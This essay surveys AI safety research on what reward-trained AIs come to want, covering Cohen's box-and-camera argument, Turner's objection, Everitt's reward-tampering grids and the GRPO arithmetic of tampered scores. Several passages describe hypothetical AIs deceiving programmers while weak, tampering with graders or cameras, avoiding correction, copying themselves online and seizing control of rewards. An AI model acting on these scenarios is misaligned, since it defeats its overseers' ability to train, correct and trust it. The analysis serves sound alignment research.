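Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in this exchange, since knowing what people meant doesn't make an AI want it. But he also argues that even an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile would eventually take someone's face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies. The AI would make copies only if each new smile added to what it values. A classifier judges one face at a time and doesn't determine how an AI should combine the judgments. An AI that valued the smiles of the people now alive might wire some eight billion faces into smiles, which would be horrific, but it would have no reason to make more faces.

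One reader states this assumption explicitly in a comment on the essay. If value is proportional to the number of smiles, the programmers' own smiles are trivial compared with the number the AI could produce by copying faces, even in a short time. The AI's good behavior while it is weak would then serve mainly to trick the programmers. A coding model that valued the total in all registers would have the same incentive. Its 0.7 for the date bug would be worth almost nothing compared with the 250 billion it could get from one terabyte.

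In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) argues that AIs should learn human values statistically, and warns that an AI might corrupt whatever generates its reward. To prevent this, he proposes that the AI judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. For example, an AI that judged the future by the values of people alive today would value the approval of those particular people, so it would gain nothing by replacing them with people who were easier to please.

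### If it values the average

An AI could also care about the average across all registers instead of the total. The table compares the two for the four date-bug scores, with a full register again worth 1.

| What the AI does | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the scores at 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Raises all four to 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Erases the three lower registers | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the four alone and builds a million full registers | 1,000,002.4 | 0.9999984 |
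| Raises all four and builds a million full registers | 1,000,004 | 1 |

Once every register is full, building more can't raise the average, because one full register gives the same average as a trillion. This AI might therefore behave much like an AI that values a single chip. But it would have a reason to stop anyone else from keeping low scores. If another company ran training in which most attempts earned less than 1, those scores would lower the average until the AI raised them or destroyed the machines.

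Averaging removes the incentive to expand only if the AI can reach every low score. Suppose the average includes every register that has ever existed, and that past training left 1,000 of them with an average of 0.5. The AI can't change the past, but it can dilute it. With N new full registers, the average is

(500 + N) / (1,000 + N)

A thousand new registers bring it to 0.75 and a million bring it to about 0.9995. It never reaches 1, so the AI always has some use for more matter. But the gains shrink quickly. A second million registers would add only about 0.00025, so the AI would take far smaller risks to get them than an AI that valued the total.

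## Why do the same training results fit several referents?

The same training run, with the same scores, could produce an AI that values one chip, one that values every full register, or one that values the programmer's approval. In every date-bug attempt, the grader's score, the message on the network and the number in memory agreed, apart from rounding. We therefore can't tell from these results which of them the AI cares about, or which it should care about.

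Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, makes this exact. Take two hypotheses about where reward comes from, H₁ and H₂, and a training record D:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)]

If both hypotheses predict the record equally well, the last ratio is 1, and a million more attempts won't change the odds. Anything that favors one referent must therefore come from the AI's starting assumptions, from the way the training algorithm changes the AI, or from an event that makes the links disagree.

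### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) introduces the problem with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. The box is always right, which removes the usual worry that people have measured the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent doesn't know at first how its actions affect the number, so it has to learn from experience.

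In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses about what this agent's reward is. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box. The proximal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera picks up. ("Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means near it.) Both correctly predict every past reward as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. But an agent that believes the distal hypothesis has to improve the world to get more reward, while one that believes the proximal hypothesis can write a 1 on a sheet of paper and hold it in front of the lens.

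Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would end up with the paper. His argument needs six assumptions.

The agent has to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what earns points.

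The agent also has to plan rationally when it is uncertain, which includes knowing when information is worth seeking. If it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares about only five more rewards, it shouldn't try to find out which is true. Cohen says this assumption can fail, because he has designed an agent that violates it, but he expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it. He has also worked on a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst forecast among the hypotheses it finds plausible. Such an agent tends to avoid anything it has never tried.

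The argument assumes that the distal hypothesis does not start out far more plausible than the proximal one. Whether that holds depends a lot on the agent's job. A chess program would have to model a planet with a computer on it that simulates the game and sends out rewards in order to take the proximal hypothesis seriously. "I get reward when I win" is so much simpler that the program would never use a move to test the proximal hypothesis. Cohen thinks the assumption fails in that case. But an agent that repairs software already has to understand files, memory and networks, so the idea that reward is whatever arrives over the network adds very little to what it must represent anyway.

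Testing has to be cheap. The agent could put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the paper shows 0.9 and the reward is 0.9, the distal hypothesis is false. Suppose that honest work earns 0.7 per step, that controlling the camera's view would earn 1, and that the test costs one step's reward. An agent that gives the proximal hypothesis a probability p and has N steps left should run the test when

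p × 0.3 × N > 0.7

With 10,000 steps left, the agent should run the test only if p is above about 1 in 4,300; with five steps left, p has to be above 47 percent. So an agent that plans far ahead has reason to test hypotheses it considers quite unlikely, while a short-sighted one would mostly leave the camera alone. Cohen says that short-sightedness makes this assumption fail.

The last two assumptions are that some sequence of actions open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward, and that an agent much more capable than people could beat them in a contest for that control. Otherwise, people would notice the paper and switch the agent off. Cohen thinks engineers could make the first assumption false by sealing the agent in a room with its operator and having it value only the reward it gets before the door opens. He is less hopeful about using other advanced AIs as guards.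 They would take over their own rewards if they could, so they would have no reason to refuse a stronger agent that offered to arrange this.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's article for general readers in The Conversation, describes what follows if all six assumptions hold. Cohen's agent starts with no preference for the camera over the box, but acquires one from an experiment with a sheet of paper. It then guards the camera much as an AI that valued its counter would guard a chip, and tries to get all the usable energy on Earth to do so.

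### Where the testing stops

The paper test shows whether reward follows the box or the camera, but it doesn't distinguish the camera from anything behind it. For example, the wire that carries the digits to the agent has always matched the camera. If the agent fed a false number into the wire, it would find that reward follows the wire, and a further test could favor the memory location where the number ends up. Each test can only move the agent's hypothesis closer to its own hardware, because a number that never reaches the hardware never counts as reward.

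Cohen's interviewers on Hear This Idea asked why the agent wouldn't go further and alter its own code. Cohen answered that an agent almost certain of getting maximum reward forever has little reason to experiment on the computer it runs on, since it might break the computer. If that is right, the agent stops at whichever link in the reward process it controls when further tests become too risky. Two agents with the same training could then guard different things, one a camera and the other a memory chip, because one ran an extra test.

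Trainers could try to teach the agent that paper doesn't count by covering the camera themselves a few times during training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as void. Cohen replies that a slightly longer proximal hypothesis fits this record as well, namely that reward is what the camera picks up unless someone presses the button. Adding more exceptions of this kind would make the hypothesis more complicated, and perhaps too implausible for the agent to test. If the agent halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, 13 bits of exceptions would take the proximal hypothesis from an even chance to below the threshold of 1 in 4,300. For an agent that cared about twice as many steps, it would take 14 bits. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this approach is reasonable.

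### Turner's objection

Cohen's agent treats reward as evidence about what it should be trying to do. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* denies that training generally produces such agents. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, the family that the coding model's training belongs to. In their simplest form, they change a network's weights θ by

Δθ = η × A × ∇ log π(action | situation)

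Here π is the probability the network gave to the action it took, ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely, A is the advantage, and η is a small number that keeps the changes gradual. Reward affects the network only through A. The coding model has already submitted its patch by the time the trainer multiplies by +0.1. The update strengthens the habits of thought that led to the patch, which may have had nothing to do with reward.

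Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The presses strengthen habits like reaching for trash that appears in the middle of its view. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would press the button itself. Nothing in its training has strengthened thoughts about the button, and pressing it would train the robot to press buttons. Less trash would then end up in the can, which is a bad result by the robot's own standards. A person who understands exactly what cocaine does to the brain can refuse it for similar reasons.

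Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce AIs that want reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness yet didn't produce people who try to maximize their fitness. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object, then training equally favors wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red things. This is the same ambiguity as with the box and the camera, but with more candidates. Cohen's agent is unsure which link in the reward chain its reward comes from, but on Turner's view, an AI might want something outside that chain, such as software that reads dates correctly.

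Turner most directly denies the assumption about hypotheses. His robot may have excellent hypotheses about the source of its reward, but to the robot they are only facts about how people train it, and they don't determine what it wants. On Hear This Idea, Cohen says that where other people describe a chess program as simply wanting to win, he would describe it as believing that reward comes from winning. In his terms, the assumption about plausibility fails instead, because the program finds the distal hypothesis overwhelmingly more likely.

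Cohen's translation works only until the program sees evidence against the distal hypothesis. An agent that believed its reward came from the box would give up that belief after getting 0.9 from a piece of paper. After the same experience, Turner's robot would learn that paper fools the camera and go back to picking up trash, unless the training algorithm reinforced what it had done with the paper. The two accounts predict different behavior, and describing both agents as having beliefs about reward hides this.

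### How well the objection holds up

Cohen doubts that an AI could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward. In his series of video games, the agent has to learn what counts as success in each new game from something it can observe, such as the score on the screen. Whatever it uses is a physical event that it could interfere with. A chat assistant might learn to aim for people saying "perfect, that's great", and could then tamper with its microphone's input. The argument works whether or not anyone calls those words a reward.

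This is a good reply for AIs that have to discover their goals as they go. It is weaker for the coding model, which can read a description of the bug and never sees its score during the attempt.

Cohen also thinks that evolution is a poor guide to future training. It is slow, and it acts only on lives that people have actually lived. Sperm banks are so recent that evolution hasn't had time to adapt human desires to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate new situations like this, predict how the AI would behave in them, and correct it before they came up. But some algorithms don't do this, including the coding model's trainer, which uses only attempts the model has made.

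Whether an AI targets reward therefore depends largely on the algorithm. A program that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward targets reward by construction. Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, would maximize reward, but he doesn't think people will train anything like it. By contrast, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024.

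The most serious problem for Turner's argument, at least for language models, is that they can think about reward from the start, because they have read about reinforcement learning before their first episode. In 2022 Turner saw no more reason for an AI early in training to think about reward than about the color of the walls, and training can't easily strengthen thoughts that an AI doesn't have. But suppose the attempt that scored 1.0 on the date bug included the thought that the grader probably runs only a few tests. With an advantage of +0.4, training strengthens that thought along with the code. In a note added to *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2025, Turner says he hadn't understood this about language models, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts. Redwood Research adds that an AI that wants reward doesn't first have to work out how reward serves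 some other goal, though that doesn't settle whether training would favor this motive over others.

So the objection refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking AIs by definition, but it doesn't show that a language model trained this way won't become one.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Turner's robot leaves the button alone because it evaluates the plan by its current goals. Everitt and colleagues formalize this idea. Suppose the coding model has a patch that scores 0.7 and could rewrite the grader to give everything a 1. If the model evaluates plans by the reward it predicts it will receive, rewriting the grader is worth 1. If it evaluates them by the score today's grader would give the result, rewriting is worth 0.7, because the patch still fails three tests.

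An agent at step k that predicts its future rewards maximizes the sum

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

over the steps t still to come. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function maximizes

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and Θ stands for the reward function's settings, which can change over time. In the first sum, the agent can raise its total by changing the settings that will apply later. The second sum uses the settings in place at step k, before the agent acts, so the agent can't influence them. Everitt and colleagues credit the second approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

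The agent's behavior also depends on whether it considers that a new reward function would change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show this with a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks over the square where a person stands, the person corrects both weights. Two other squares let the agent flip the weights itself. Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three.

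| How the agent judges a plan | What it does | Reward per step at the end |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Sets both weights to +1 and brings in everything | 3 |
| By today's function, expecting a new function to change its later actions | Avoids the person and the weight squares, and brings in the rocks | 2 |
| By today's function, ignoring that its later actions could change | Walks past the person, who corrects the weights, and brings in the diamond | 1 |

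The agent that does what the designers wanted gets the least reward. The agent that brings in the rocks never tampers with its reward function, but it makes sure nobody corrects it.

Turner's robot could have the same problem. If it avoids the button to protect its concern for trash, it also has a reason to protect that concern from its trainers. A footnote in *Reward is not the optimization target* quotes the researcher Quintin Pope as saying that such an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. An AI might therefore seize its reward button even if it had no interest in reward.

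The result about present reward functions depends on what the present function rewards. Everitt and colleagues assume that it scores the state of the world, regardless of how anyone later sets the reward function. They also assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The result doesn't cover an AI whose present goal is a high number in a counter.

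An agent that judges by its present reward function can still falsify what the function receives, as in a delusion box. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, today's function would count a picture of a diamond taped to the camera lens as a diamond, much as Cohen's agent gets the number on the paper. One remedy, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that remembers taping a picture to the lens doesn't believe the picture shows a diamond that is really there. But the reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and if it interprets some of them wrongly, the agent could gain by coming to hold those beliefs.

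These results apply to agents that plan in a specified way, and a trained network might plan differently or hardly plan at all. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that the choice of algorithm affects how agents treat their reward function. Some versions of a method called SARSA may naturally produce agents that protect it, while Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore changes to it.

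### What the AI notices just before the reward

Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) offers an account of how an AI could settle on one link even though its training record fits several. Byrnes has in mind an AI that learns as it acts and has a value function, a learned estimate of how good each situation is, which guides its plans. In the simplest case, where the reward comes immediately after the situation, each experience changes the estimate V by

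V ← V + α × (R − V)

where R is the reward and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose that α is 0.5, that each press of the button brings a reward of 1, and that the AI watches a person press it three times. The value it gives to the sight of a press rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The AI could also get reward by shorting the wire behind the wall. If it has never tried this, the value of doing so stays at 0, or at whatever value it carries over from similar situations.

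On Byrnes's account, knowing that shorting the wire would produce a reward isn't enough to make the AI want to do it, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them. But if the AI shorted the wire once and got a reward of 1, the value would jump to 0.5, and it would have a reason to do it again. Two AIs with the same knowledge of their hardware could want different things because only one of them had ever tampered with it. Turner agrees that experience matters, and advises trainers to keep the button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing the button would do to it.

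Cohen's agent would try to control the wire as soon as it was confident that the wire determined its reward, whether it had learned this from an experiment or an engineering manual. But Byrnes's AI might read the same manual and still want a person to press the button.

*Reward button alignment* lists conditions that would make a button press the AI's most likely goal. The AI should already understand the world fairly well and be able to see each press, perhaps through a video feed. Any other rewards, such as one for satisfying its curiosity, should be much smaller or switched off, so that the press stands out. Byrnes distinguishes wanting the press from wanting reward itself, just as a hungry person wants food rather than the reward that eating triggers in the brain. He thinks an AI trained with the button probably wouldn't want reward as such, though he can't rule it out.

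Hiding the reward button from the AI should change what it wants. In Byrnes's example, an AI sends an email, and its trainers pause it while they read the email and choose a reward. The reward arrives as soon as they restart it, so the AI never sees anyone press a button. To the AI, the reward seems to come from sending the email, and it learns to find sending a good email satisfying in itself. Byrnes doesn't trust this approach, though it sounds much safer. He expects the AI to learn to value seeming to do the task over doing it, and to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid misbehaving. He thinks it would then try to copy itself onto the internet to gain power.

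In the comments, Byrnes says that his view is compatible with Turner's. Turner argues that an AI won't inevitably want its reward button pressed, while Byrnes argues that trainers could produce this desire if they wanted to. He adds that Turner was probably thinking mostly of policy-gradient methods, while he himself is thinking of AIs that plan with a model of the world, as he believes the brain does.

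The coding model is trained the way Turner describes, so Byrnes's account fits it only loosely. In the simplest version of that training, every choice in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the last thing that happened before the score gets no special credit. Even so, training would tend to strengthen whatever the model does more often in its better attempts. For example, it might strengthen the habit of working until the model's own test run prints "10 passed". The model sees that line, but it never sees the score, the signal or the counter. If it came to want anything from this experience, it might want the line on the screen, tests that pass or a program that reads dates correctly. Its training record would fit all three equally well.

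## Which referents would current training methods favor?

The coding model's record is consistent with a desire for the line on the screen, for passing tests or for correct dates. Training methods might still make some desires more likely than others, because they differ in what they use as a score and how they use it to change the weights. Engineers make these choices to get training to work, not to shape what a model wants, so any conclusion about which referent of reward they favor is an inference.

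### The numbers that trainers use

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three kinds of reward for language models. One kind, verifiable rewards, comes from an automatic check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The checker compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on a program, and often gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The date-bug grader gives finer scores, with eleven possible values from 0 to 1.

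Rewards from human feedback usually come from a reward model, a second AI that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a number r, and the difference between two numbers predicts which answer people would choose:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 3 points more than B, the formula predicts that people would choose A about 95 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 to both scores doesn't change this prediction, so the formula sets no natural zero or maximum score. A model seeking a perfect score would therefore have no particular number to aim for.

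For tasks such as essays, which have no automatic check for correctness, trainers can write a rubric, or list of criteria. Another language model judges the answer on each criterion, and the trainer combines the verdicts into one number.

Some tasks have a measure that can keep improving. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores

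S = 0.3 + T_baseline / T_kernel

where T_baseline is the running time of a standard implementation and T_kernel is the running time of the model's kernel. Matching the standard implementation earns 1.3, running ten times as fast earns 10.3, and the formula has no ceiling.

Money is another such measure. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a model that learned to haggle over goods. Its reward combines the seller's gain from its deals with how well it keeps to the task's constraints. It closed fewer deals in the first 20 steps of training, then recovered as it learned to make better counter-offers. It ended with a higher reward than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which closed more deals than any other comparison model but accepted some poor offers. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had models buy fruit and vegetables for a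 simulated wholesaler and measured the profit after 90 days.

### Why trainers limit them

Trainers have long been wary of using such numbers directly. In 2013, researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained a program on Atari games, which award points on very different scales. They replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that the same learning rate would work for all the games. This clipping kept the program from distinguishing large rewards from small ones, but it could still gain by scoring more often because the total was not limited.

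Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, also reward fast kernels, but they pass the speed through a curve that levels off. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one that runs s times as fast as the baseline scores

1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.8))

The table compares the two formulas. The two teams measure speed against different baselines, so only the shapes are comparable.

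| Speed relative to baseline | Baronio and colleagues' score | Tehrani and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 100.3 | 1, after rounding |

The curve reaches exactly 1 at a speed of about 18 in standard 32-bit precision, so kernels faster than that earn nothing extra. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) describes a kernel-writing reward that also limits the credit for speed, so that a few extreme timings don't dominate what the model learns.

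Bansal and colleagues show that an extreme value can badly distort training. They had the model run the business four times from the same saved morning, late in the 90 days, through to the end. When they scored these runs in dollars, a crashed run counted as a loss of $65,000. One crash lowered the group's average so much that training strongly reinforced the surviving runs, even those that made over $3,000 less than a recorded run from the same morning. After a few updates, the share of runs that finished had fallen from 100 to 69 percent.

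Their alternative reduces profit to a single bit, 1 if the run beats the recorded run and 0 if it doesn't or if it crashes. With this score, 94 percent of the runs finished. In one group, the recorded run had lost $3,632 and the model's four runs lost $2,725, $2,883, $3,725 and $3,737. The two runs that lost less than the recorded run each got an advantage of +1, and the other two each got −1, so the $158 difference between the two better runs had no effect on training.

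A very high score from a reward model may no longer mean a better answer. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with PPO, an older training algorithm, and tried several ways of rescaling the score. They then had another AI compare the model's answers from before and after this training. When the model was trained on the raw score, the newer answers won 0.1 percent of the comparisons, adjusted for length. They won 70.8 percent when the researchers instead took the difference between the model's score and a reference answer's score and put it through a curve that levels off at 1.

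Other ways of rescaling did much worse. Subtracting the running mean of the scores and dividing by their standard deviation left the model with 0.03 percent, and cutting scores off at one standard deviation from the running mean left it with none. Those limits rise as the scores rise, so the model may always have had a higher number to pursue. That can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling by the highest and lowest scores so far also uses moving limits, yet gave 67 percent.

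### Dividing by the spread

The weights respond to the advantage, and many trainers calculate it in a way that discards the size of the scores. Baronio and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which divides each attempt's distance from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. To find it, one squares each score's distance from the mean, averages the squares and takes the square root. If four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The date-bug scores of 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.3 have a standard deviation of about 0.27, which gives advantages of about +0.37, −0.73, +1.46 and −1.10.

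Now suppose that the model tampers with its score in one attempt. If the measure of speed has no cap, this might only require manipulating the timer. If the standard implementation takes a second and the timer shows a microsecond for the model's kernel, the ratio of the two times is a million.

| Scores in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| 0, 1, 1, a million | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
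| 0, 1, 1, a trillion | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 1, a million, a trillion | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

A score of a trillion gets no more reinforcement than a score of a million when the other scores in the group are far lower. In a group of n attempts, no advantage can exceed √(n − 1), which is 1.73 for four attempts and 3.87 for sixteen. The tampering also nearly erases the difference in reinforcement between good and bad work. In the group with the million, the advantages of the attempt that scored 0 and the attempts that scored 1 differ by only about 0.000002.

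The size of the number does matter when two attempts tamper. In the last row, only the trillion is above the mean, so training discourages writing a million about as strongly as it discourages failing the task. If a model had learned to tamper on most attempts, training would keep favoring whichever attempt wrote the largest number. A model that bypassed the grader could therefore get a lot of practice in preferring larger numbers, which an honest model would not get from a grader whose scale stops at 1.

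This escalation might stop well before the counter reaches its maximum. If the training code squares each score's distance from the group mean in standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a score above about 2 × 10¹⁹ in a group of four makes the standard deviation overflow to infinity. Dividing by it makes every advantage in the group zero, so the tampering earns no reinforcement.

Dividing by the spread of scores can also undo a ceiling on them. Suppose two kernels run 10 times as fast as the baseline and two run 12 times as fast. Tehrani and colleagues' curve would score them at about 0.99990 and 0.99999, and GRPO would turn those scores into −1 and +1, just as if two kernels had failed and two had been perfect. Training code usually weakens this effect by adding a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A hard cap prevents the effect, because if every speed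 above 10 counts as 10, all four attempts tie and training doesn't favor the faster ones.

### What each kind of score gives practice in

A coding model trained only on passes and failures never gets a score above 1. It would write the same patches whether it wanted to pass, to score at least 1 or to get the largest possible score. Training gives the model no practice in preferring a score of 2 to a score of 1, but it doesn't penalize that preference either. A fixed scale therefore adds no push toward an unbounded desire, though we can't infer that it produces a bounded one.

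A bounded reward can still encourage a model to want more of something if the model can't see the pass mark. If a model scores 1 for beating a profit target it doesn't know and 0 otherwise, every extra dollar raises its chance of scoring 1. A model that simply wanted as much money as possible would then do very well.

Open-ended scores directly train a model to seek ever higher scores, since a kernel that runs four times as fast beats one that runs twice as fast. The model might come to want fast kernels, a large speedup ratio in the evaluation report, or a large reward, and each would lead to different behavior after takeover. Physical limits cap the speed of a kernel, but the AI could keep raising the ratio by slowing down the standard implementation. The size of the reward would be limited only by the memory available to store the number.

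Baronio and colleagues' training may favor the reported result as the referent of "reward". Their model writes a kernel, reads its evaluation results, and tries again, four times per task. Unlike the coding model, which never sees its score, this one sees measurements of its work just before it acts on them. If Steven Byrnes is right that an AI comes to want what it notices just before a reward, the reported result is a good candidate for what this model would want, though his account concerns AIs that learn differently.

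How trainers add up the scores could also matter. Baronio and colleagues give each kernel its own score plus a discounted share of the scores of later kernels in the same attempt, with a discount factor of 0.4. Suppose three kernels in a row score 0, 1.3 and 2.3. The failed one receives

0 + 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3 = 0.888

because it led to something better. But a kernel two turns later counts for only 16 percent of its score. If the model could give up 0.3 points now to gain a full point two turns later, an AI that wanted the highest total for the attempt would do it, and training would discourage it. This setup favors an AI that cares mostly about its current turn and the next one or two.

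The researchers also tried rewarding each kernel with the highest discounted score from that point on, instead of the sum of those scores. The sum favors producing several good kernels, while the maximum favors producing a single excellent one. An AI that carried the preference for the maximum over to reward might be satisfied with one very high record, while an AI trained on the sum might want many. In the researchers' tests, training with the sum and a discount factor of 0.4 led to the most improvement over eight turns, so they used it for the final model.

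### Totals that carry over

When training compares attempts within a group, carrying a total over from task to task largely fails to make an AI value a counter, even though it seems like the natural way to do so. Suppose the trainer adds each date-bug score to a running total that already stands at 500. The four attempts end with totals of 500.7, 500.4, 501.0 and 500.3. Subtracting the mean removes the 500, so the advantages are the same as they would be without the running total. Bansal and colleagues rely on the same cancellation. Their four runs share everything that happened before the saved morning, so earlier profits don't affect the comparison.

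Training would probably favor a desire for a running total only if the total affected how well the model did on its tasks. For example, the coding model might have a visible balance of points that it spends on computing time. A high balance would then help on later tasks, so a model that guarded its balance would score better than one that ignored it. The wholesale simulation has a similar balance within a single episode. The model starts a new conversation each morning with only its notes and the business's records, but the cash carries over, and running out of it ruins later purchases. If training gave a model a lasting desire for a high number, that desire seems more likely to be for a balance like this than for a number in the trainer's memory, which the model never sees.

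All these inferences assume that a model will want in new situations what training rewarded it for pursuing, but it may not. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Language models also learn a great deal from text before this training. A model that has only ever received zeros and ones knows from that text that people usually want more money or more points, so if it wants a score, it might likewise want a higher one than it has ever received.

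### Motives that earn the same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, offers a general way to compare motives. It treats a motive as a pattern inside the AI that favors actions the AI expects to lead to a certain result. A motive gains influence if the actions it favors earn high reward. To predict which motives will do well, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram from the AI's actions, through its reward, to the influence its motives will have once the company deploys it. They then place the object of each motive on the diagram and ask whether pursuing that object would also bring about the reward.

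The essay's example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Three kinds of AI could earn the maximum reward: one that wants reward, one that wants power later and earns reward now to keep its influence, and one with a well-balanced mixture of narrower desires, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model. Training selects among them only by reward, so it can't favor one if all three earn the maximum.

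The motives that developers intend usually score a little lower. Suppose one of the ten date-bug tests requires an incorrect date. A model that wants correct dates fails that test and gets 0.9, while a model that wants to pass tests gets 1.0. If a group contains two attempts of each kind, GRPO gives the first kind an advantage of −1 and the second +1. Because GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group, the one faulty test pushes against the intended motive as strongly as if the honest patches had failed every test.

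Mallen and Shlegeris treat the number used in training as the reward that matters. An AI that wants a high number in the log files does just as well in training as long as it can only get one by writing a good patch. It stops doing well if it can edit the log without changing the number used in training. For example, the AI could log a perfect score for the attempt that scored 0.4 on the date bug, but that attempt would still have an advantage of −0.73.

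The same reasoning applies to the other links in the reward chain. Training can favor one referent over another only in attempts where the model pursues one at the expense of the other. Successfully forging the message to the trainer would favor the signal over the person's approval, and overwriting the stored number would favor the counter over the signal. Trainers try to prevent both kinds of tampering. Better security would keep training from rewarding them, but it would also leave the AI's referent undetermined.

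The essay mentions that an AI might value something outside the reward chain, such as certain patterns of activity in its own network, because during training those patterns accompanied things that led to reward. The essay compares this to the role of happiness in people. Such an AI would behave much like a reward-seeking one during training, but it would choose to enter a machine that gave it the right experiences without the achievements. After takeover, it might have no interest in the grader, the network or the trainer's memory, since it could produce the patterns directly.

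### What could break the tie

When several motives earn equally high rewards, which one training produces depends on what the essay calls implicit priors, the factors other than reward that make some motives more likely. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer of the network's parameters to represent than many separate habits, which would favor reward-seeking and power-seeking over a mixture of habits. There are many more possible long-term goals than kinds of reward, which might favor power-seeking. But wanting reward for its own sake takes less reasoning than seeking power, and if an AI in training never has reason to do anything but earn reward, any other purpose might fade from disuse, leaving a desire for reward.

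These considerations favor different referents, and nobody has a good way to weigh them. According to the essay, training also probably won't find the best-scoring motives. Many models finish training without trying a cheat that would have scored well, so they never learn it. An AI that trainers catch cheating early might avoid that cheat for the rest of its training, even once a subtler version would work.

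The variety of the scores may matter more. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, an AI could score nearly the maximum by having a separate desire for each, such as passing tests in programming and pleasing a reward model in conversation. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might do something like this, relying in ordinary chat on a sense of what satisfies users but reasoning about graders when a task resembles its training. With many kinds of grader, an AI with narrow desires keeps running into tasks they don't cover, while one that works out what each grader rewards can handle them all.

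*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, turns this idea into a mathematical model. In some attempts the AI reasons about its reward, and in others it relies on a skill specific to the task. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and each improves with use. Some of what the AI learns in one environment carries over to similar ones. In a single environment, the specific skill can become dominant if it catches up before reasoning about reward has become common. With more environments, the AI practices reasoning about reward in all of them, so that approach can spread faster.

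In the simulations, enough variety in the training environments makes reward-seeking win even when the AI almost never reasons about reward at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of such reasoning multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor. This result assumes that reasoning about reward earns more on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as specific skills do. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably also carries over well, though nobody would call it reward-seeking. The essay warns against taking the model's details too seriously and proposes experiments to test them.

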